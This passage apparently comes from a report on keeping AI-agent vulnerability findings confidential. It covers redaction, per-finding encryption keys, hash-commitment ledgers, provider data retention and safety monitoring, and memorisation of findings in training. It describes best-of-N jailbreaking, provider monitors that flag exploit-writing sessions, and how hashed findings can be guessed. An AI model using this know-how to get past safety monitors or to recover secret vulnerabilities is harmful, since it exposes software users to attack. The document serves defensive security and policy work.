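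Routine checks of findings shouldn't require anyone to unseal the agent's transcript. DeepBinary's judge decided whether a report was valid from the written explanation and the results of rerunning the reproducer, without seeing the transcript or the reproducer's source code. However, DeepBinary copies the agent's complete transcript into every report. That is convenient in a benchmark, but at a security firm, anyone who opened one report could read about every other vulnerability from the same session. A report should carry the transcript's number instead of the transcript itself.

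A company whose systems agents have entered may also ask for the records. Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the traces of the agents that had entered the company's systems. According to The Decoder, the agents had also obtained credentials on four other platforms, so complete transcripts could expose those platforms' weaknesses too. With a separate action log, an operator can tell each company which of its systems the agents reached and when, and unseal only the parts of the transcripts that concern that company.

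## Redacting records while keeping proof of what was found

An operator can divide the findings database the same way as the logs. A manager counting open severe flaws doesn't need their locations, and an auditor checking who knew of the palette bug in June doesn't need the image that triggers it. The operator can split each finding into four parts and decide separately who may read each part.

| Part | For the palette bug | Who needs it |
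|---|---|---|
| Existence | Finding 12, filed on 3 June, severity high | Managers and auditors |
| Affected project | The image library | Whoever contacts the maintainer; teams whose products use the library |
| Location and cause | The palette code copies as many colours as the file declares | Whoever checks or repairs the flaw |
| Reproducer | The malformed picture | Whoever confirms the flaw or tests the repair |

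A vulnerability's location and cause should get the same protection because a person who has one can usually work out the other. Both need nearly as much protection as the reproducer.

### What redaction leaves behind

Suppose the tool log contains this invented line:

> 3 June, 10:40:52; agent 7; imagelib; load_palette, src/palette.c line 212; wrote 900 bytes into a 768-byte buffer; input crash-300-colours.img; severity high

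A simple redaction tool removes the names of the project, function and file:

> 3 June, 10:40:52; agent 7; [removed]; [removed]; wrote 900 bytes into a 768-byte buffer; input crash-300-colours.img; severity high

The name of the input file still reveals the flaw. Even without it, the sizes would reveal the flaw to anyone who knows image formats, because 768 bytes holds 256 colours of three bytes each, and 900 bytes holds 300.

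It is safer to build the redacted line from a short list of permitted fields than to hunt for words to remove:

> 3 June, 10:40:52; agent 7; project 4; finding 12; severity high

Even this redacted line shows that an agent found something serious in project 4 on the morning of 3 June. If a reader learns from an invoice or a calendar what software "project 4" refers to, they can identify that software in every line with that number. The operator could give each finding its own project code, but then an auditor could not tell when two findings concern the same software.

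Free text is the hardest part of a record to redact. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* gives a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sha.c:733". A tool that hid only the separate location field would have left the file name and line number visible in the title.

### One encryption key for each finding

Redaction produces a safer copy but leaves the original as dangerous as before, so the operator can encrypt the original. When an agent files a finding, the system creates a random key, encrypts the location, cause and reproducer with it, and stores the result in the database. A separate service holds the key and checks and logs each request to read the finding. Someone who steals only the database therefore can't read those details.

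If each finding is encrypted with its own key, the operator can delete a finding by destroying its key. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody can edit. If the whole database shared one key, destroying it would erase every other finding too. At 32 bytes each, separate keys for all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidates would take up only about 1.2 megabytes. The operator can also encrypt the reproducer with a second key, then destroy that key early and keep the explanation.

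Losing an encryption key by accident makes a record unreadable, just as destroying the key on purpose does. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a ledger that stores encrypted records on ordinary disks and keeps the keys inside a protected area of the processor. If the ledger service crashes, it may lose the keys, and users may then lose access to their records. Losing the record of an unrepaired vulnerability that nobody has reported would be serious, so the operator needs to back up its keys. However, a finding can still be recovered until the last backup of its key expires, so deletion takes seven days if key backups are kept for seven days.

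Destroying the key also leaves copies outside the encrypted record readable. The picture that triggers the crash may still be in a scratch directory, and an engineer may have pasted the explanation into a chat. Backups from before the operator introduced encryption contain the finding in plain text. A search index is easier to overlook. It lists words alongside the records that contain them, so an entry linking "load_palette" to finding 12 would still reveal the faulty function after the key is destroyed. The operator should index only the permitted fields, or encrypt each finding's index with that finding's key.

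An operator can test the redaction procedure with a fake finding that contains an invented word. The operator destroys the key, waits for the key's backups to expire, and then searches the indexes, logs, chats and restored backups for that word. Any match is a copy that the procedure missed.

### How a hash commitment preserves proof

An operator that destroys a finding may still need to prove later that it had the finding on a certain date. It can prepare for this with a hash commitment, by publishing a fingerprint of the text beforehand. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper about certifying AI models, gives the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, which means that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the text, and binding, which means that nobody can later produce a different text that fits. The usual recipe includes a random value:

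commitment = hash(random value, text)

The operator opens the commitment by publishing the text and the random value, so that anyone can recalculate the hash. Somebody must keep both, because the hash alone doesn't prove what was found. If the operator includes the exact text and the random value in its report to the maintainer, the operator can destroy its own copy and the maintainer can still open the commitment.

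In April 2026, when Anthropic announced the bug-finding abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, it published 15 hashes of files about flaws it could not yet describe. For three attacks that give someone already using a machine more privileges than they should have, it hashed the report and the reproducer separately, so it can publish the report and keep the reproducer secret. Anthropic acknowledged that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which could be empty. Readers can judge the files only after Anthropic publishes them.

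### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic extended the practice to a public ledger in May 2026. Coopersmith (2026) noted on the oss-security list that the ledger started with 1,611 entries, and that "disclosed" there means reported to the maintainer, not made public. By 2 November it had 7,349 entries. Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash, a 128-character fingerprint, with more details added beside it in stages.

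| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project and type of bug, with a link to a page about the finding |

The linked page normally includes the hashed text so that readers can check it against the hash. An extra space or a different field order would change the hash, so Anthropic sorts the fields and removes the spaces between them before hashing.

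Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the entry stays in the ledger with its hash and commitment date, struck through and marked as withdrawn. If it withdraws an entry after revealing the finding, the identifier and any public advisories also stay, with the date and sometimes a reason. Entries that duplicate another of Anthropic's findings have a separate label.

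Without these rules, a company could publish hashes of a thousand guesses, reveal the ten that turned out to be right and quietly delete the others. In the November ledger, the failures stay visible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates, together 28 per cent of the total. Outsiders still cannot tell what most of them were. A withdrawn entry may be a mistake or a flaw that somebody else had already reported, but Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the new text has a new hash.

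### Guessing the text behind a hash

A hash function is hard to run backwards, but anyone can run it forwards on a guess. Suppose an operator hashes only the project, the function and the type of bug. If there are 1,000 likely projects with 10,000 functions each, and 20 types of bug, the number of possible texts is

1,000 × 10,000 × 20 = 200 million

An attacker who computes a million hashes a second can try all 200 million possible inputs in 200 seconds. The attacker can compare each hash with every entry in the ledger, so one pass would expose all the findings.

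Putting a long random value in front of the text before hashing it prevents an attacker from guessing the description and checking the guess against the hash. With 256 random bits, the attacker would have to try about 10^77 values for every description. *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026) adds a fresh random value to its commitments because account balances have a limited range, and somebody could otherwise test every amount. The value must be different for each finding and must stay secret until the operator opens the commitment. Once every copy of the value is deleted, nobody can use the old hash to confirm a guess about the deleted text.

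Anthropic's documentation lists every field in the hashed text, and none is a random value added to prevent guessing. Neither of two published texts for wolfSSL flaws contains one. The identifier makes guessing harder, though probably by accident. It ends in eight characters, such as KNXJMVYC, and the ledger hides it until the disclosure window closes. If those characters are random and each has 32 possible values, as the published examples suggest, there are about 1.1 trillion possible identifiers. Trying each one with 200 million descriptions would take about 7,000 years at a billion guesses a second, and the attacker would also need to know the exact second at which Anthropic created the record.

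However, the identifier is a poor substitute for a secret random value. Anthropic's reports include a request to quote it in correspondence, so it could easily end up in the subject line of an email. An attacker who saw it there and got the discovery date from the ledger would have to try 200 million descriptions with each of that day's 86,400 seconds, which would take less than five hours at the same speed.

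Most texts are safer than this because they include a description that nobody could guess word for word, but some contain very little. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*, which concerns forged signatures, has empty fields for the description, location, technical details and steps to reproduce. Its title is unusual enough to be hard to guess, but a record with empty fields and an automatic title like the one for sha.c would be much easier to guess. Anthropic could prevent this problem in new entries by adding one random field.

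### Opening one part at a time

A single hash over the whole text also prevents readers from verifying a partial disclosure. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic published details of a critical wolfSSL flaw that let attackers forge security certificates. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that the company is withholding the hashed text because it mentions other findings that are still secret. Readers can therefore study the flaw in detail but cannot check the account against the ledger.

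The four-part division avoids this. The ledger entry itself shows that a finding exists, and the operator hashes the other three parts separately, each with its own random value:

part hash = hash(random value for that part, part)

ledger hash = hash(project hash, location hash, reproducer hash)

To reveal only the project, the operator publishes its name and random value, together with the hashes of the location and reproducer. A reader calculates the project hash, combines it with the other two and compares the result with the ledger. The location and reproducer stay hidden. Each part needs its own random value, because a project name hashed without one would take only 1,000 guesses to find.

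The disclosed fields of a record can reveal what is in the hidden ones. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes commitments with fields that the owner can open one at a time. Its examples show that opening a few fields of one record can let a reader deduce a warhead's location in an earlier record, or learn that two records concern the same warhead. In a record of a software flaw, a phrase such as "same mistake as finding 9" would have a similar effect, so references to other findings should go in a separate field.

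Anthropic's format has a field for a separate hash of the reproducer. That field is empty in both published wolfSSL texts, so those commitments don't cover a reproducer.

### What a ledger entry proves

Once Anthropic publishes the text behind an entry's hash, a reader can be confident that the text existed when the hash became public and that nobody has changed it since. The proof covers only the hashed text. The page on forged signatures contains a long technical analysis, but the hash covers little more than a title, the project, the type of bug and the severity ratings. Part of the analysis must have been written after the 5 April commitment, because it describes the released fix.

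The commitment date in Anthropic's ledger is weaker evidence than it looks. In May, Anthropic wrote that people could use the ledger to prove when it committed to a finding, but by November it was warning that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than when the hash was calculated or published. Anthropic says it revealed the forged signatures finding on 20 May, two days before the ledger opened. Unless Anthropic had published the hash elsewhere, outsiders first saw it when they could already read the finding, so the hash doesn't help prove when Anthropic knew. Anthropic reported the sha.c flaw on 26 March but dates the commitment 52 days later. An operator that wants a convincing date should send each hash to an independent timestamping service on the day it files the finding.

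A ledger cannot prove that it is complete. An operator could leave out an embarrassing finding, and outsiders would not see that a hash was missing. Anthropic lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report, so most of its 37,966 candidates have no entry. A hash also does not show that the operator reported a flaw promptly, deleted the other copies or protected its reproducers.

### VulnCheck's criticism and Anthropic's changes

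VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger in June 2026 in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He called it a meaningful first step but found that it had not changed in the nearly three weeks since its launch. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 would do so within a month. The ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 repaired flaws, although all 27 had one. It also omitted the one CVE number that Anthropic had mentioned when it announced Mythos Preview, as well as the measurements behind its severity ratings.

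Anthropic added a large batch of entries to its *Disclosure ledger* in late August. Garrity (2026) then objected in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so its reveal dates did not match the days when outsiders could first read the findings. Anthropic had promised in an early description there to publish each hash as soon as an outside firm validated the finding. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

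Severity ratings are most of what a reader can see in a sealed entry. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A sealed entry marked "high" may therefore turn out to be much less serious, like the sha.c flaw, which its maintainer rated low.

Garrity's doubts about what share of the findings are real are less convincing. He noted that withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered repaired ones, 247 to 202, but a duplicate can be a real flaw, and an edit is enough to withdraw an entry.

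His complaint that the totals do not match is stronger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings at the time, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic then usually waited 45 days between a patch and full publication, which could explain some of the difference. But by 2 November, all 421 patches were at least 68 days old, and the ledger still marked only 217 findings as fixed. Duplicates may explain some of the rest, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

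Anthropic has since fixed several of the problems, though perhaps for its own reasons. It updated the figures in October and November, added the missing CVE number and the warning about commitment dates, and began labelling large numbers of duplicates. Advisory numbers published by mistake now stay visible with a line through them. The ledger still gives severity as a single word, without the measurements Garrity asked for.

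On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high and critical flaws had not been published by the deadline. Anthropic gave the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports. Outsiders could have worked out much of this delay from the dates in the ledger, as Garrity did in June, but the hashes could not ensure that Anthropic published on time.

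## The copy kept by the model provider

Even if an operator encrypts, redacts and deletes every record of the palette bug on its own systems, the company that ran the model may still have a complete copy. A hosted model usually keeps nothing between requests, so the agent's software sends the whole conversation again each time. By the end of a session, a single request can contain the source code, the faulty line, the failed attempts and the program that triggers the crash. Someone who stole that request from the provider's logs would need little else to exploit the bug.

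### How zero data retention works

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and replies after answering. Its servers still hold the prompt in memory while they run automated safety checks and generate the reply, then discard both prompt and reply. Anthropic's *API and data retention* promises no storage "at rest", which means on disks or other lasting storage, once the reply has gone back to the customer. If the customer uses prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing the same opening text in several requests, a processed form of the prompt stays in memory until the cache expires.

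Customers have to ask for the arrangement. Anthropic enables it organisation by organisation, and OpenAI requires prior approval, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026). Neither company offers it on consumer plans.

A bug-finding agent can easily send data outside the protection of a zero-retention arrangement by using the wrong tool. Anthropic's code execution tool runs programs in a container on the company's servers, which keep the container's data for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps batch job data for 29 days, and it normally keeps uploaded files and the transcripts of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. Under the ordinary zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic's systems generally accept requests that use these features and keep the data for each feature's usual period. If the agent tests its malformed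 picture with the code execution tool, the picture may therefore stay on Anthropic's servers for up to 30 days despite the operator's contract. The bash tool avoids this because it runs commands on the operator's own machines.

Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default, but a second set may be available through Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives organisations access to records of their staff's use. That set is kept for six years by default and excludes local sessions covered by zero retention.

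If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years, whatever retention arrangement the customer has. Operators of bug-finding agents are more likely than most customers to be flagged, because these systems screen for programs that exploit memory errors. A false alarm could preserve the palette reproducer for more than twice as long as the slowest repair in the Mozilla breach took.

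### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a general option for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The first Covered Models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Prompts and replies stay in storage for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

The company keeps a copy because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Spying and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of customers' credentials, which should particularly worry operators of bug-finding agents. Someone using an operator's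 stolen credentials would send requests much like the operator's own, so a change in the pattern of requests might be the only sign of the theft.

These examples explain why Anthropic wants some history, but not why it needs 30 days of it. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out, Anthropic says only that it must store data for "a meaningful period of time".

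By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can supply their own encryption key for certain stored data, and their cloud provider then records each operation that Anthropic performs with the key.

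If a flaw takes more than a month to repair, the provider's 30-day copy exists while the flaw is most dangerous. For example, if the palette repair is 60 days away and the half-life for rediscovery is one year, a thief who takes the copy on its last day still gains about 29 extra days of knowledge. If users have the repair within a week, the copy is harmless for most of the 30 days.

An organisation that already has zero retention can accept the 30-day rule in one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep zero retention in the others. It can then use the Covered Models only for its less sensitive projects.

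### The reaction and the move to customer-held storage

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored its private questions. The foundation had much the same problem as a bug-finding operator, since nobody can make a leaked test question secret again. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the model. Anthropic had acknowledged in a report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

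In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which puts the stored conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. Under EFS, Anthropic's systems send an encrypted record of each exchange to the customer's storage and then delete their temporary copy. The record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and reply, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

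Monitoring software then looks for suspicious patterns across the records. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, described occasional 15-minute scans to Metz. If the software detects a possible problem, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the report lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the numbers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the prompts or replies.

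Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, Metz reports, although according to Willing's headline Anthropic is dropping its retention requirement. Under EFS, one fewer party therefore holds the palette finding, but the finding is kept for just as long. An operator that wants to erase its transcripts after a week will still have encrypted copies for about three more weeks.

The encrypted records may not help a customer respond to an alert because, as Exame notes, the customer's own staff cannot read them directly. A customer that has already deleted its ordinary transcripts might receive a suspicious session's ID number and have no readable text to check.

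Customers now have to answer the alerts themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a period its software examines at once, and that on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in that company's environment.

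### Which rule applies in December 2026

Anthropic's help pages disagree because the company updates them at different times. Anthropic's main page on the subject did not list EFS on 25 November, two days after the beta opened. By 4 December, Anthropic had added it there and renamed the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR". Anthropic's list of Covered Models still describes EFS as something it is introducing in phases. Taken together, the pages give these rules for an operator that uses Claude directly from Anthropic:

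| Model and use | Anthropic's copy | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 30 days | EFS, or a temporary exemption for a company's internal applications |
| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for approved partners only | 30 days | EFS, or express permission from Anthropic |
| Models not on the Covered list, such as Opus 5.5, in ordinary use | Depends on the account's settings | Legacy ZDR, with eligible tools only |
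| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in the Cyber Verification Program | Required for everyone enrolled | An existing exemption for Fable or Mythos, for internal use only |
| Any flagged session | Up to two years | No general opt-out; ask how the clause applies under EFS |

The third row is somewhat unclear because Anthropic states that it does not keep conversation content by default for models outside the Covered list, but on the same page calls the 30-day retention setting "standard". An operator should get zero retention confirmed in writing even for these models.

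Customers who run bug-finding agents are the most likely to fall under the fourth row. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens Claude's cyber safeguards for vetted security professionals. Code review doesn't require enrolment, but Claude may block an unenrolled user who tries to validate an exploit. By default, the programme requires human review of automated safety flags. An operator that moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 to avoid the 30-day rule may therefore face a retention requirement again when its agents start writing reproducers.

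The programme's exemption covers an organisation's own products and its independent bug-bounty research, but not security work for customers, which needs separate approval. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, members must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Data stored there under the ordinary 30-day rule, by contrast, stays with Google. Anthropic plans to let eligible members store their own data once EFS is generally available.

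Operators should save a dated copy of the terms they rely on, because the terms can change. For example, Anthropic may change or withdraw the temporary exemption for Fable. Without the old text, an auditor would struggle to tell whether a decision was reasonable when the operator made it.

### OpenAI's zero retention and Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had announced its own answer to the problem on 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero retention available to eligible business customers and previewed Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key only the customer holds.

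When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. Its staff cannot read the content unless a customer chooses to share some of it to appeal a decision. Another exception is possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention in specific cases.

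The two systems are now very similar, but Anthropic requires its customers to keep 30 days of data, while OpenAI's announcement gives no period. The bigger practical difference is that OpenAI never made its business customers give up zero retention first.

Both systems create a problem for honest bug hunters. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack. The search for the palette bug would look much the same, since the agent maps the library, looks for a weak point and writes a file that breaks it. The operator's action log would usually show that someone had authorised the work.

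OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September. The system's rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), but as of early December no public copy of the paper seems to exist. Customers still depend largely on OpenAI's description. Anthropic published a white paper on its June rule, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found few technical details about EFS and no independent audit of either company's design.

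The same article distinguishes between what a provider's employees can read and what its systems can read. Monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation to examine it, wherever the conversation is stored. A customer-held key prevents staff from reading the stored text, but an attacker who took over the monitoring software might still be able to read it.

Confidential computing is meant to reduce this risk. The model runs inside a protected area of the processor, and the hardware produces a signed statement identifying the software running there. The customer's computer checks this statement before sending anything. In November, OpenAI began testing this approach, called Private Inference, with a small group of companies. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source alternative, with a prototype that runs on commercially available Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

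The signed statement identifies the software but doesn't prove that the software keeps no copy, so someone independent still has to inspect the code. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining difficulties.

### What security firms promise their customers

Security firms advertise zero retention. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes and sells AI security testing, requires zero retention from its model providers and forbids them to train on customers' data, according to *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026). The company names Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as its providers. Its agents receive only the data they need for a task, and their session is cleared afterwards.

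"Zero data retention" applies to HackerOne's suppliers, and HackerOne itself still keeps records. Singh and Prins also promise full audit trails of what the agents did and why, and customers can search their past findings through a chat tool. The post doesn't name the models HackerOne uses, so a customer should ask whether any of them is a Covered Model or needs the Cyber Verification Program and, if so, what Anthropic has agreed to.

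Xint, which sells AI code analysis, makes the fullest argument for zero data retention. In Xint's *Why Zero Data Retention Should Be Non-Negotiable When Your Team Uses LLMs*, Leano (2026) points out that a security test sends source code, the locations of flaws and working reproducers to the model. If the provider logs them for 30 days, an intruder has that long to find them. Without logs, the intruder would have to intercept requests as they arrive, which is much harder.

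This reasoning is sound for a single theft but, as with deletion, weaker against an intruder who stays and may be able to watch new requests. Leano also writes that zero retention "eliminates" the danger from logs, without accounting for flagged sessions. Leano gives no example of anyone stealing findings from a model provider. Xint deletes customers' source code within two days, but Leano doesn't say how long the company keeps the findings. Both firms need customers to trust them with unreleased code, so they have a commercial reason to stress the risk at the provider and say less about their own copies.

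### When a court orders the provider to keep data

A court can also require a provider to keep data past its normal deletion date. In 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that, according to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because the company had never stored their data.

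Such an order could cover an operator's findings even if the case had nothing to do with software flaws. A 30-day limit does not prevent this, because the order can arrive while the copy still exists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could demand logs on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. The operator would at least probably learn of such a demand and could raise the danger of exposing unrepaired flaws.

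### How an operator can choose

The operator should first ask the same questions of every provider in the chain, including the cloud company and any firm whose product passes requests to the model. The contract terms Leano recommends are a good start, and the 2026 changes suggest several more.

1. For which models, accounts and tools is the retention period zero, and does the system block a request that falls outside the arrangement?
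2. What counts as retention? The answer should cover caches, backups, reasoning, metadata and the records that safety software creates.
3. What happens to flagged content, who can read it and for how long? A firm that writes exploits should ask how often its kind of work triggers a flag.
4. Does the answer change if the agents work for clients or need looser cyber safeguards?
5. How can the customer check? Useful answers include audit rights and a log of each use of the encryption key.
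6. How much warning will the customer get before the terms change, and will the provider report a breach or a court order?

If a model good enough for the job comes with zero retention, the operator should normally use it. Otherwise it has to choose between three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Better when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short provider copy | The code is public, cheap models can find the flaw and a repair is days away | The operator cannot shorten the period, and a flag or court order can extend it |
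| Customer-held storage | The job needs a leading model, and the code is private or the flaws are hard to find | The operator must secure the storage and answer alerts |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | The client forbids any outside copy, or no provider will accept the work on suitable terms | The model usually finds fewer flaws, and the operator must run the hardware |

Customer-held storage is only as safe as the customer's cloud account. A bank with a large security team can probably protect its records as well as a model provider can. A three-person consultancy might be better off with a 30-day copy at the provider than with a storage account that nobody monitors.

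A local model can miss many more vulnerabilities than a hosted one. In the Windows tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights, found about a sixth as many bugs as GPT-6 Sol. Attackers can still find the flaws that the weaker model misses. For an ordinary open-source library, missing those flaws may well be worse than the risk of the provider keeping a copy for 30 days. That risk matters more for a company's private payment system, where a stolen finding is worth more to an outsider. Running a local model on hardware rented from a cloud company also involves an outside party, though one with no routine need to read the conversations.

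Dividing the work between hosted and local models by project protects more than dividing it by task. The operator can search the public image library with a hosted model and use a local model, or customer-held storage, for the client's private code. Using a leading hosted model for the search and a local one for the reproducers keeps exploit code away from the provider and makes a flag less likely, but the provider still receives the location of the flaw, which carries most of the risk when a flaw is hard to find.

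## Whether findings should be used to train later models

If a model provider trains a model on a prompt that contains a finding, the finding may also end up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Deleting the stored prompt after 30 days does not change the weights, so anyone who uses the model might still get the finding without stealing a file.

If training raised each searcher's odds of finding the palette bug from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the chance that at least one of 50 independent searchers finds it would rise from about 1 per cent to 64 per cent, by the earlier formula.

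### How a finding reaches the weights

A provider can train directly on an agent's transcripts, for instance when a researcher works from a personal account that permits it. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026), a paper on recovering API keys (passwords that programs use) from models, lists agents' execution traces among the ways private material may enter training data. Because each request usually repeats the whole conversation, a session of 200 requests can include an early note about the palette code almost 200 times. Removing duplicates before training would cut this to a few copies.

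Laboratories can also turn flaws into practice tasks. The model searches the faulty program, an automatic check runs any reproducer it writes, and training reinforces the attempts that cause the right crash. A findings database would suit this well because each confirmed entry includes a way to check the answer. Kim and colleagues write that several leading laboratories already use DeepBinary, their Windows benchmark, to evaluate new models. Evaluation alone doesn't change a model's weights, but some successful runs produce reproducers for flaws that Microsoft has not fixed. A laboratory that later trained on those runs would put knowledge of those flaws into its next model.

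Public advisories reach training data whatever the operator decides. Once a maintainer publicly discloses a flaw, companies that scrape the web can collect the description, the fix and sometimes a reproducer.

### Memorising one flaw and learning to find others

A model trained on the palette bug might memorise it and name the faulty function without seeing the code. It might also get better at noticing unchecked counts in any program. An operator can prevent the memorisation by deleting its records of the bug before anyone trains on them, but a model could still learn the general skill from textbooks, ordinary code and thousands of published flaws.

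A model can memorize a handful of training examples without gaining any skill from them. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted questions and answers from standard tests into the training text of language models. On three of the tests, a single copy raised the models' scores on the inserted questions. The models mostly did no better on other questions from the same tests, and on one test they did worse.

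*Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers evidence of real skill. It describes PovGen, a system whose models had extra training in writing reproducers. PovGen found five flaws in four open-source projects, two of them buffer overflows like the palette bug and three memory leaks. The flaws were previously unreported, so no advisory could have supplied the answers. The paper also argues that memory cannot explain why PovGen did substantially better than general-purpose models, since those models may have seen the same public flaws. That argument is weaker, because extra training can also make a model better at using what it has memorised.

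### Repetition, timing and model size

*Hubble* is the most useful experiment on memorisation because it randomised which texts went into the models' training data. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They inserted book passages, fictional biographies and test questions into the training data between 0 and 256 times each. The larger models memorised texts after fewer copies. Models trained on more text needed more copies, because the inserted texts were a smaller share of their training data.

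When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end. Inserting the same texts only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout training.

Other experiments also found that larger models memorize text more easily. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that a model needed about 64 exposures to recite text word for word at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 3 billion and 16 at 8 billion. It suggests that a model with 70 billion might need only two or three. Extrapolating from its three measurements gives nearly four, but both figures are guesses about a model much larger than any tested.

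*Democratizing AI* (2025) did train models of that size, using 200 documents for each test. After six passes, models with up to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1 per cent of the documents exactly. Two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised about 5 per cent after one pass, and 47 and 67 per cent after six. However, a model with 405 billion parameters memorised more slowly than the 70-billion ones. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models memorise faster even when the training data has no statistical structure, which suggests that they could also memorise the arbitrary-looking bytes of a reproducer.

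None of these experiments used vulnerabilities, but they suggest which routes are most dangerous. A model would probably retain little from a single mention of the palette bug among trillions of tokens of web text. It would memorise the same finding much more easily if a laboratory put it in a small set of practice tasks, added late in training and repeated many times.

An attacker also doesn't need the model to recite a report. In *Hubble*, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 16 copies of a biography. When the prompt included most of the rest of the biography, the model revealed private details from it almost every time, but it did much worse when the prompt included only a name. Someone searching the image library for vulnerabilities will give the model the library's code, which provides a lot of context.

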